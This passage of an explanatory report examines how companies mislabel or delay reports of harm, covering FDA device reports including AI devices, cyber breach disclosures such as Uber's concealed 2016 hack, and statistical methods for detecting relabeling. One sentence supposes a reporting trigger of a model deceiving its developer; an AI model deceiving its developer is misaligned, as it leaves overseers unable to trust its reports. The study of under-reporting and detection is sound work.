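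BD, which makes infusion pumps, had the most late reports of any company. It told MedTech Dive that after an inspection in March 2020, it reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018 and found events it should have reported. The late reports did not come from delayed customer complaints, it said. If so, BD had already recorded these events as service records, but recognized them as adverse events only when it reread them, after the 30-day limit had passed. BD's explanation also suggests that some of the lateness results from enforcement, because a company that never rereads its service records will have fewer late reports.

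Delay can do serious harm even if a company eventually files every report. Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a platform that will publish reports in real time. It was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May, but The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) was still using the old database in mid-July. Faster publication should help outsiders, but it can't shorten the time a report spends with the manufacturer.

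### Summary reports

Until 2019 a manufacturer could also keep events out of MAUDE with the FDA's permission. Under the alternative summary reporting programme, approved companies sent the agency a quarterly spreadsheet instead of a separate report for each event. This was presumably meant to avoid processing thousands of near-identical forms. But the public could not see the spreadsheets, and Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, writes that the programme concealed severe injuries. A surgeon who searched MAUDE before choosing a device might have found only a handful of reports and reasonably concluded that it rarely failed.

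The companies were following a procedure that the FDA had approved, so they were neither relabeling nor under-reporting events. But the procedure had a similar effect, because an event's category determined whether anyone outside the FDA would see it. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*, released two decades of reports.

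A study published in The BMJ in November 2026, which Kenner describes, found that summary reporting had continued through exemptions that the FDA never announced. The rule allows this, since the agency may grant exemptions at its discretion. MAUDE now has fields that show whether a report summarises several events and how many, so the newer reports are not hidden as the spreadsheets were. But companies often filled in these fields badly. In 11% of the summary reports, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

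The study also found that 57% of the summary reports used the code for an adverse event "without identified device or use problem", and that 38% gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. The first code, which attributes the event to neither the device nor the user, is sometimes correct, since a patient can have a complication that nobody could have prevented. It is also common outside summary reports. In openFDA, the agency's data service, it was the third most frequent problem code between June and October 2026, with 71,178 uses, compared with 9,528 for "Use of Incorrect Control/Treatment Settings", one of the codes for a user's mistake.

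A manufacturer can't avoid reporting an injury by blaming the user, so it may benefit more from a vague code than from "user error". It can use a vague code without providing evidence or blaming a customer, and analysts then have nothing specific to search for.

### When the device contains AI

Reports filed after sale matter more for AI devices because so little evidence exists from before they are sold. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of the AI devices on the American market by December 2025 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

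*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that 215 of the 5.1 million reports in MAUDE from 2015 to 2019 concerned products that consist only of software. A report about software inside a scanner or pump would be filed under the machine.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. A system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor sold to consumers by DarioHealth together accounted for 594 of the reports. Manufacturers classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the person who first reported it was a health professional.

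Some reports filed as malfunctions described users' mistakes. DarioHealth filed one about a customer who had used an expired cartridge of test strips, and another with the conclusion that "there was misuse of the device". Babic and colleagues reasonably give this as a reason not to treat a large number of reports as a sign of a dangerous product. But the reports also let researchers see that people use expired strips, a problem a company could address.

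Babic and colleagues also criticise a report about HeartFlow, whose product analyses blood flow to the heart. A patient received a negative result, later developed serious chest pain, and needed an urgent procedure. HeartFlow reported an injury, then found that the mistake was an analyst's rather than the software's. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" inaccurate because the device didn't cause the harm. But the rule supports HeartFlow's choice. The product had given a false result that may have delayed treatment, and such an injury is still reportable when a person made the mistake. If companies adopted the stricter reading, they could again use "user error" to leave events out.

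### A wrong answer may not be a malfunction

"Malfunction" clearly describes a pump that stops, but it is hard to apply to a model that gives probabilities. Babic and colleagues use the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may have been good, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but no single patient's report would show this.

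The legal definition adds to the difficulty because it measures a device against the claims in its labeling. Suppose a scanner is labeled as finding 90% of tumours. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, it should miss about 100, and the manufacturer can truthfully say of each miss that the scanner performed as specified. If a hospital with an older population starts using the scanner and it misses 200 out of 1,000, the extra 100 are evidence of a failure, but nobody can tell which 100 they are.

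If a missed tumour leads to a death or serious injury, the case must be reported if the scanner may have been a factor, even if it didn't malfunction. Wrong answers can go unreported when they haven't yet hurt anyone, or when nobody connects the harm to the device. A drop in accuracy in one group of patients could continue for a long time without producing a reportable event. Doctors who find a triage tool useless may also just ignore it and have no reason to tell the manufacturer.

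Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices with generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale.

### TruDi and the missing denominator

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, used FDA reports to examine the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons navigate during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021. In about the three years before, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. Two people who had strokes have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to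 their injuries.

Johnson & Johnson, which used to own Acclarent, referred questions to the new owner, Integra LifeSciences. According to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026), Integra replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during operations in which something went wrong, and that no evidence links the AI to any injury.

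Integra is right about what the reports can prove, and the FDA says much the same of every report in MAUDE. The FDA also warns against using the database to calculate rates or compare devices, because nobody has to report how often a device is used. Reports of TruDi problems arrived roughly nine times as often after the change as before it. If surgeons were also using the system nine times as often, the risk per operation would not have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also lead people to report events they would previously have ignored.

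But because of the same weaknesses, the reports can't rule out that the AI was at fault. To find out whether it was, an investigator would need the number of operations before and after 2021 and the system's recordings of the positions it displayed for the surgeon's instruments. The manufacturer is much more likely than the FDA to have both.

### Carelessness or strategy?

The reports Lalani and colleagues found openly mention the patient's death, which is the clearest evidence against deliberate mislabeling. A company that wanted to hide a death would probably not write "patient expired" in the narrative. The people who fill in the forms often know very little about the event. In some of DarioHealth's reports, for example, the customer had refused to help or never replied.

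A manufacturer can also mistakenly choose too serious a category. DarioHealth filed the only two death reports among the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined, and both indicated that the device was not involved. Two reports are too few to establish a pattern. Lalani and colleagues looked only for deaths in milder categories, so their study can't show whether errors favour the manufacturer overall.

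However, a manufacturer can write an honest narrative and still choose the category strategically. The managers at Dallas/Fort Worth left the radar recordings intact and still kept errors out of the official count for almost two years. Choosing a milder category has the same effect if few people read the narrative, and the manufacturer knows that the FDA receives a large number of reports.

The evidence of misconduct by particular companies is stronger for failing to report problems than for mislabeling them. Between 2002 and 2013, about 32,000 women complained to the manufacturer of Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, but the FDA received only 1,023 reports. Some complaints may not have met the reporting threshold, but it is hard to believe that 97% fell below it.

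Everhart and colleagues could not determine why manufacturers filed reports late, and their findings are mixed. Among dated reports, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk devices were late, against 6.9% for the lowest-risk ones. This is worrying because the FDA most needs to hear about problems with high-risk devices. But manufacturers were late less often with reports of deaths than with reports of injuries or malfunctions, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were mainly trying to delay the most damaging news.

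## How have companies avoided calling a cyberattack a reportable breach?

Breach laws leave companies more room to stay silent than American device law does. When hackers steal a company's data, the company often has to disclose the theft only if it is serious enough, and the company makes the initial judgment about whether it is.

### Three tests of seriousness

Suppose hackers copy the passport scans of 40,000 guests from a hotel chain with $10 billion in yearly revenue. The chain spends $2 million on repairs and legal advice.

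A 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for news that can't wait for the next quarterly report. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, not within four days of discovering it. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", but the rule doesn't set a fixed number of days. The hotel chain could reasonably conclude that $2 million doesn't matter to its investors and file nothing, unless it expects guests to stay away.

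Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to notify the national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Criminals can use passport scans for identity fraud, so the hotel chain would have to notify the authority. If it had encrypted the files and the hackers had no key, it probably would not have to.

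Every US state has its own breach law, and many contain a risk-of-harm exemption. In Florida, a company does not have to notify the people affected if it investigates, consults law enforcement, and reasonably concludes that the breach is unlikely to cause identity theft or other financial harm. California has no such exemption, so a company must notify residents when somebody has acquired their unencrypted personal information. A hotel chain might therefore have to notify its Californian guests of a theft but not its Floridian ones.

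The exemptions have a sensible purpose, since people who receive a letter about every harmless slip will stop reading the letters. But a company has to judge the risk early, when it may not know what the hackers took. A finding of "no evidence of misuse" may mean only that nobody was able to check whether the data was misused.

### Uber's $100,000 "bug bounty"

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in code that Uber had left on a public website, and used it to download information about tens of thousands of drivers from Uber's data store. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating the company's data security. Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its security chief in 2015, and he testified to the FTC about how Uber encrypted data.

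In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private code, found more keys and used them in much the same way. According to the court opinion by McKeown (2025) in *USA v. Sullivan*, they downloaded about 600,000 unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* adds that they took the personal details of 57 million customers. According to the opinion, Sullivan learned of the theft in mid-November, about ten days after his testimony, and he and his team knew that the news would "play very badly" given what Uber had told the FTC.

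Uber tracked down the hackers and got them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as "research" into "vulnerabilities". It paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outside researchers for finding and reporting security flaws. The programme normally paid no more than $10,000. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data. Sullivan helped draft the agreement and told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He didn't tell the company's general counsel, although he told other employees that he had.

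Sullivan kept approving statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach, more than a year after it happened. In 2018 Uber agreed to pay the states $148 million over the delay.

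This is stronger evidence of strategic relabeling than the Dallas/Fort Worth case, where investigators could not establish the managers' motive. Sullivan's team had a clear reason to avoid the word "breach", and the agreement omitted the download, the fact that made the label wrong. The label also explained the $100,000 payment, for which the company's accountants would have wanted a reason even if the theft stayed secret.

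### Why Sullivan's defence failed

In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

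On the obstruction charge, Sullivan argued that the trial judge should have told jurors to look for a link between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The appeals court said the standard instruction already implied that link, because jurors had to find that he knew of the investigation and intentionally tried to obstruct it.

Sullivan also argued that the jury might have convicted him only for staying silent, when he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. But Uber did have such a duty, and someone who wilfully causes a company to break its duty can be guilty of obstruction. The court concluded that jurors who found that Sullivan had withheld information to influence the FTC would realistically also have found that he had caused Uber to withhold it.

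Sullivan's main argument on misprision was that the agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The court held that authorisation depends on whether the access was permitted when it happened, and that the hackers' conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA". McKeown pointed out that Sullivan's reading would also endanger genuine bug bounties. If a company could grant permission after the fact, it could also withdraw it after the fact and turn an honest researcher into a criminal. Hackers could also steal data and demand backdated permission along with the ransom.

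As a fallback, Sullivan argued that he had sincerely believed the agreement made the access lawful. The court answered that an agreement with that purpose would have described the incident accurately. Sullivan had also still called the hackers "unauthorized" in an email a year later. He had helped prosecute a hacking case, which made it hard to claim he did not know hacking was a serious crime. He also objected that jurors had seen one hacker's guilty plea, but the court considered the plea fair evidence that somebody had committed the felony.

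Sullivan's convictions depended on two unusual facts: the FTC was already investigating Uber, and outsiders had committed a felony that he could conceal. If a company records an AI agent's failure as a user error, there may be no pending investigation and no felony to conceal, in which case prosecutors would need some other law.

### Known intrusions described as risks

A company can also make a breach sound minor without inventing a category for it. In 2019 and 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' network management product, Orion, and used it to enter customers' systems. In October 2024, the SEC settled charges against four technology companies over what they had told investors about intrusions linked to the attack.

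Security Affairs' *SEC fined 4 companies for misleading disclosures* lists the penalties, and PYMNTS's *SEC Alleges 4 Companies Downplayed Cybersecurity Incident in Public Disclosures* gives some of the wording.

| Company | What it knew, according to the SEC | What it told investors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Two intrusions had taken gigabytes of data | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | $4 million |
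| Avaya | Hackers had accessed emails and at least 145 shared files | Hackers had accessed a "limited number" of email messages | $1 million |
| Check Point | Hackers had entered its systems | Intrusions were a risk, in generic terms | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Which code the hackers had taken, and how many encrypted credentials they had accessed | Hackers had stolen some code and accessed credentials, without those details | $990,000 |

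Unisys and Check Point kept describing the risk much as they had before the attack, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. A statement that hackers *could* enter a company's systems is still true after they have, but it misleads investors, who will assume that nothing has happened yet. Avaya's statement about emails may have been accurate, but it left out the shared files.

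The SEC accused the companies of negligence, not intent to deceive. They settled without admitting or denying its findings, as Miller Nash's *Cybersecurity Transparency Under Fire* notes, so no court ruled on the charges. The charges relied on older rules against misleading investors because the statements predated Item 1.05.

### The hindsight objection

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure* reports that they accused the agency of making rules through enforcement, relying on details that were not material, and second-guessing the companies. A company has to describe an attack while it is still investigating, and years later almost any omitted detail can look important.

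The objection is weak for Unisys because, according to the SEC, the company knew about both intrusions when it called the risk hypothetical. It is stronger for Mimecast, which had told investors about the attack. The dispute in that case was over how much technical detail investors needed.

The SEC sued SolarWinds itself, along with its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims, including those about how SolarWinds had first announced the attack, which he said relied on "hindsight and speculation". He let the SEC pursue claims that an earlier statement on the company's website had exaggerated its security. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case, but said this did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

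One of the dismissed claims was about severity ratings. Before the main attack became known, two customers had reported suspicious activity involving Orion. SolarWinds' staff rated both incidents as low severity, so its procedure didn't send them to the executives who decided on disclosure. The SEC argued that this showed inadequate controls. The judge disagreed, because staff can misapply a reasonable procedure without the procedure being deficient. To penalise wrong severity ratings, a regulator therefore probably needs to show a pattern of them, or that somebody chose a rating to avoid disclosure.

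### Do companies withhold the worst attacks?

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne tried to measure how often listed companies withhold news of cyberattacks. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), their summary of the study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, covers 276 attacks on 156 American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders found it or at the same time. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days but said nothing until an outsider revealed it. In the other 86, an outsider revealed the attack and the company treated it as immaterial.

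They then compared share prices with the market as a whole, on the assumption that a bigger fall means a more damaging attack.

| Group | Change around the news (to three trading days after) | Change over about a month |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then revealed by others | −1.47% | −3.56% |

The researchers inferred that companies disclose mild attacks and withhold severe ones. Other measures give weaker support for this. The companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, but only 32 companies in these two groups had published an estimate, and the difference could be due to chance.

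They also used Dye's model, in which a manager discloses an attack only if the news would lower the share price by less than the discount investors apply to every company that stays silent. If the losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly from zero up to this limit, their average of 0.72% implies a limit of 1.44%. Dividing that limit by 3.56%, the average loss from withheld attacks, gives the chance investors assign to a silent company hiding an attack. On this estimate, managers disclose only when investors already put that chance at about 40%.

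The 40% figure is the least convincing part of the study. The withholding companies' share prices did not fall in the days before the news came out, so there is no sign that investors suspected anything. Dye's model also assumes that outsiders can't discover withheld news, but they discovered every withheld attack in the sample.

The comparison of share prices has problems too. Severe attacks are probably easier for outsiders to notice, so the 47 may have been worse than the withheld attacks that nobody found. Investors may also have caused some of the fall by punishing concealment or expecting lawsuits. When the researchers controlled for the reported damage, withholding was still associated with an extra fall of about 2.3%, although that estimate is imprecise. The study is decent evidence that some companies hid serious attacks, but it can't show how many did.

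This research is mostly evidence of under-reporting. The researchers write that companies usually justify silence by calling an attack immaterial, and that the real reason is probably fear of lawsuits. But in the 86 cases treated as immaterial, share prices rose by 0.27%, which is indistinguishable from no change, so investors seem, on average, to have agreed with the label. In 30 of those cases, the company hadn't called the attack immaterial, and the researchers had counted its failure to respond as a claim of immateriality.

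Companies may withhold fewer attacks when their duty to disclose is clearer. Those incorporated in states that required them to notify the attorney general of certain breaches withheld about 12% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere. This comparison is rough, because breach laws generally apply based on where the affected people live, not where the company is incorporated. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required disclosure than when the threshold left them discretion.

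### Disclosures since the 2023 rule

Some of the first companies to use Item 1.05 reported more than they had to. In January 2024, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each used it to announce that hackers linked to the Russian state had got into employees' email. Both said the incident had not materially affected their operations. That May, Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to put such announcements under Item 8.01, a general category for other events, and to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found to be material.

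This makes Item 1.05 more informative, since investors can now read it as an admission that an attack was serious. It also makes the choice of item matter more. Item 8.01 is voluntary and has no deadline, so a company that prefers it has a reason to decide that an attack is immaterial, or to put off deciding. A study of the rule that counts only Item 1.05 filings will miss the attacks that companies announced under Item 8.01. Counting both would still miss the attacks that companies never disclosed, so a rise in filings would not show that companies were withholding attacks less often.

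Attackers can also use a disclosure rule to threaten victims. In November 2023, a month before companies had to start complying with the new rule, the ransomware gang AlphV said it had complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink, one of the gang's victims, had failed to disclose the attack.

The rule has since come under review. In January 2026 the SEC's chair invited comments on a wider set of disclosure requirements, aiming to avoid immaterial disclosures (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Five banking and securities associations replied in April, asking the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, or else to narrow it and add safe harbours for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity, according to a summary on the legal blog freewritings.law.

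A second federal rule has yet to take effect. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA must first issue a detailed rule. It published a proposal in 2024 and held further public meetings in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). It expected to finish the rule by September (Nextgov, 2026, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*), but the final rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

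Under CIRCIA, an organisation has 72 hours to report, starting when it reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. That belief is harder to postpone than a formal decision about materiality, but the organisation must still judge whether the incident is "substantial". The reports will be confidential, and the Act limits their use in lawsuits and enforcement, so an accurate report should do an organisation less harm than a public filing would.

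### A record of every breach

Unlike the American securities rule, Article 33(5) of the GDPR requires companies to document every personal data breach, including those they decide not to report. The record must cover the facts, the effects and the remedy, in enough detail for the regulator to verify that the company complied with Article 33. European regulators also recommend recording the reasons for any decision not to report.

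Suppose a clinic emails a patient's test results to the wrong doctor, who deletes them and confirms this in writing. The clinic can reasonably decide that the patient is not at risk, and it records the breach in its register with the doctor's confirmation. An inspector who finds 60 similar entries from one year can see a problem with the clinic's address book that no single entry would have shown. The inspector can also compare the register with the security team's tickets and ask why an event in one is missing from the other. A register of AI events that a company decided not to report could work the same way.

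Regulators do enforce the duty. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for notifying a breach late and documenting it inadequately. Four years later, it fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach at Facebook, including €3 million for poor documentation. Fines of €450,000 and €3 million are small for such companies, and a firm that expects to lose much more by notifying might risk keeping a poor record of the breach.

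The register also stays with the company until an authority asks for it. Florida, by contrast, requires a company that uses the state's risk-of-harm exemption to record in writing its decision not to notify, keep the record for five years, and send it to the state within 30 days. Officials can then question a decision about a breach they would otherwise never have heard of.

Neither method stops a company from falsifying or omitting an entry. But if Uber had been required to keep such a register in 2016, Sullivan's team would have had to either record the theft of 600,000 licence numbers or omit an event for which the company had just paid $100,000.

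## How can relabeling be detected from outside?

Leaks, lawsuits and inspections exposed most of the wrong labels described so far, usually one event at a time. An outsider can also look for relabeling across many records at once, using methods mainly from auditing and epidemiology.

### Matching two records of the same event

The most direct test is to compare the company's record of an event with one made by someone who has no stake in the company's label. The second record could be a police report, a hospital file, a customer's complaint or another organisation's server logs. Both records need a date, a place or account, and the name of the system so that investigators can tell whether they describe the same event.

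The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) searched hospitals' incident systems for cases in which an earlier review had found that Medicare patients came to harm in hospital. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that half were missing. In many cases staff did not consider the event to be harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 recorded events to outside authorities, and that they had reported five.

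Matching fails if the analyst joins records of two different events, because a difference in their causes then looks like relabeling. It also fails if the second record isn't independent, as when a police officer writes down the company's explanation.

Suppose that in one year companies report 120 harmful AI agent failures to a regulator, and a consumer body records 90. Forty-five events appear in both lists. For 18 of them, the company gives the cause as "user error" and the consumer body gives it as system failure.

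The labels therefore conflict in 18 of the 45 matched events, or 40%, and investigators can open those 18 files first. A conflict doesn't show which record is right. A customer may blame the agent for their own mistake, and both records can be partly right, as they may be for the Kiro outage. The 40% figure also doesn't show that companies mislabeled 40% of all 120 reports, because all 45 matched events drew complaints, and customers probably complain more when they disagree with the company. Even if the 45 were a random sample, the true rate of conflict could be anywhere from about 27% to 55%.

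Investigators should also count the opposite conflicts, in which the company blamed its system and the customer recorded user error. If there were only two, random filing errors would be very unlikely to produce the 18-to-2 split, but they could easily explain an 18-to-15 split. Even a lopsided split shows only that the labels favour the companies. A narrow definition that staff apply sincerely would have the same effect, so investigators need other evidence of motive.

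### Estimating what both lists missed

Investigators can use the same two lists to estimate how many events neither contains. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to count animals. The regulator's list contains 45 of the consumer body's 90 events, or half. If it also contains half of all events, then its 120 events imply a total of about 240. The two lists together name 165 different events, so about 75 would be missing from both.

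*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which compared official death records with church records, uses an equivalent formula to estimate the number of events missing from both lists. It multiplies the number found only in one list by the number found only in the other, then divides by the number found in both. Here that gives 75 × 45 / 45, which is again 75. Allowing for chance alone, the total could be anywhere from roughly 200 to 275.

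The estimate also depends on strict conditions. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which matched reports of drug side effects with hospital records, names six, including that both lists use the same case definition, that all true matches are found, and that the sources are independent. Relabeling interferes with the first. If companies don't tell the regulator about events they call user error, those events are missing from its list, and the estimate can't separate them from events the companies never recorded.

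Famous events make the estimate too low. Suppose 30 of the 45 shared events made national news, and every event that made national news entered both lists. Of the remaining events, the regulator lists 90 and the consumer body lists 60, with 15 on both lists. The estimate for these events is 90 × 60 / 15 = 360, which brings the total to 390 instead of 240 and the number of missed events to 225 instead of 75. An analyst who didn't separate out the famous events would think reporting was much more complete than it was.

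*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that records include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents but 62% to 81% of deaths, which suggests that large incidents are easier to notice.

Lists can also take cases from one another. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) show in *Recapture or Precapture?* that standard capture–recapture estimates can be seriously biased when one source refers cases to another. Agarwal and Nene found that the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of AI incidents, was one of the AI Incident Database's most frequent contributors. In *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, Kolomiiets (2026) merged aviation records from 128 sources and decided against capture–recapture for a similar reason, because the global lists that could have served as an independent check were already in the merged data.

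The estimated total can also be too high, because two lists that cover different kinds of event will overlap too little. A third list helps analysts test whether the sources depend on each other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists.

### Changes in the mix of categories

Large-scale relabeling should change the share of a company's reports in each category, even if each report looks plausible. To detect this, an outsider needs report counts by category and date, and the dates when rules or bonuses changed.

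Suppose a company records 200 failures a quarter and attributes 20 of them to users. It then ties managers' bonuses to the number of agent failures. The next quarter it still records 200 failures, but attributes 50 to users, and agent failures fall by 30. The steady total is suspicious, because a real improvement in the agent would normally have reduced it. The shift could still have an innocent explanation, such as a new product that attracts beginners.

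Comparing companies or sites helps rule out causes they share. Auditors used such a comparison to show that Dallas/Fort Worth was out of line with other facilities. One company's figures can mislead on their own, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) show in *Whose Risks Count?*. They studied the AI risks that companies disclose to American investors and found 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a new type of risk. Only 6% of these followed a similar incident involving the same company in the previous year, while 94% occurred in 2023 or later. A change that looked like a company's response to its own failure was usually part of a general shift after the release of ChatGPT.

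The normal mix of causes is also hard to establish. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, classified the causes of severe incidents at Microsoft. Customers' incorrect use accounted for 14.1%. Adding operators' errors (12.7%) and misconfigurations (13.1%), which were also typically human mistakes, raises the share to about 40%. Two honest companies could therefore report 14% and 40% "user error" for the same incidents because they define the category differently.

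Where a reporting duty depends on a numerical threshold, an outsider can check whether events cluster just below it. In the United States, some minor robotaxi crashes are reportable only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Suppose companies estimate the damage at $900 to $1,000 in 60 crashes and at $1,000 to $1,100 in only 10, while the neighbouring bands contain about 30 each. Some of the estimates are probably too low, though the pattern can't show which ones. The main obstacle is that companies often don't have to report events below the threshold, so the outsider would need another source, such as insurers' repair bills. The test also doesn't work for triggers that aren't measured on a scale, such as whether a model deceived its developer.

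### Re-reading reports without the label

Independent readers can classify reports again without seeing the company's label. Lalani and colleagues did something similar when they looked for deaths in device reports filed under other categories. The readers need the full narrative and written instructions. At least two people should read each report, because if they often disagree, the categories are too vague to show that the company chose the wrong one.

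Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If two readers agree on 85% of reports and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

Language models make it practical to re-read thousands of reports. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 9,001 AI incidents and compared its answers with a person's on 100 of them (kappa 0.92). They also had a smaller Claude model classify a tenth of the incidents. The two models agreed well on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90 over three runs), but less well on which organisation had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84), which matters more for deciding who was responsible. Because both models come from the same developer, they may make the same mistakes, so the comparison with a person is stronger evidence.

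A published kappa can overstate agreement between labelers. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.93 for the causes of Microsoft's incidents, but that was the best result from several rounds of labeling.

Analysts can then compare how often readers disagree with each other and how often they disagree with the company. If the rates are 10% and 30%, vague categories probably don't explain the whole difference. However, the readers see only what the company wrote. Cruise's first crash report to NHTSA didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, so several readers could have agreed perfectly about an incomplete account.

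### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, an auditor selects closed cases at random and examines the evidence behind each label, including the logs. This is the best way to estimate how often a company's labels are wrong across all its recorded cases. It requires the company's consent or a legal power to inspect, and the auditor has to draw the sample, since the company could otherwise offer its most carefully prepared files.

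If a company has closed 5,000 cases as "user error" and an auditor finds that 12 of a random 100 were mislabeled, the best estimate is 600 mislabeled cases, with a range of about 320 to 1,000. A small sample can contain no errors even when the full set has many. Kolomiiets checked a random 60 of 3,441 automatically merged aviation records and found no false merges, but the true error rate could still have been as high as 6%, or 205 merges. An auditor would need to check about 370 cases and find no errors to lower that limit to 1%.

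An audit of closed cases also misses events that nobody recorded. The hospital investigators avoided this by starting from harm to patients instead of the hospitals' incident files. An AI auditor could sample an agent's work sessions instead of incident tickets. But if one session in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will most likely contain no such failures. The auditor would have to sample more heavily from sessions with warning signs, such as deleted data, and correct for this when estimating the failure rate.

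Audits fail if the company has already deleted the logs. Even a good audit shows only how many labels are wrong, not whether anyone chose them because they carry lighter consequences.

### What AI incident data allow

The public databases contain a lot of text but little of the evidence these methods need. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also lists 5,312 hazards. The entries are mostly based on news reports and rarely include an AI system's logs.

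Even counting the events is difficult. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an incident can become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries, but three individual cases were left after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

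They also divide the route from an event to a public database into six filters. If 70% of incidents passed each filter, about 12% would reach a database. A successful "user error" label stops an incident at the second filter, attribution to AI, so the databases are least likely to contain the incidents that researchers studying relabeling need.

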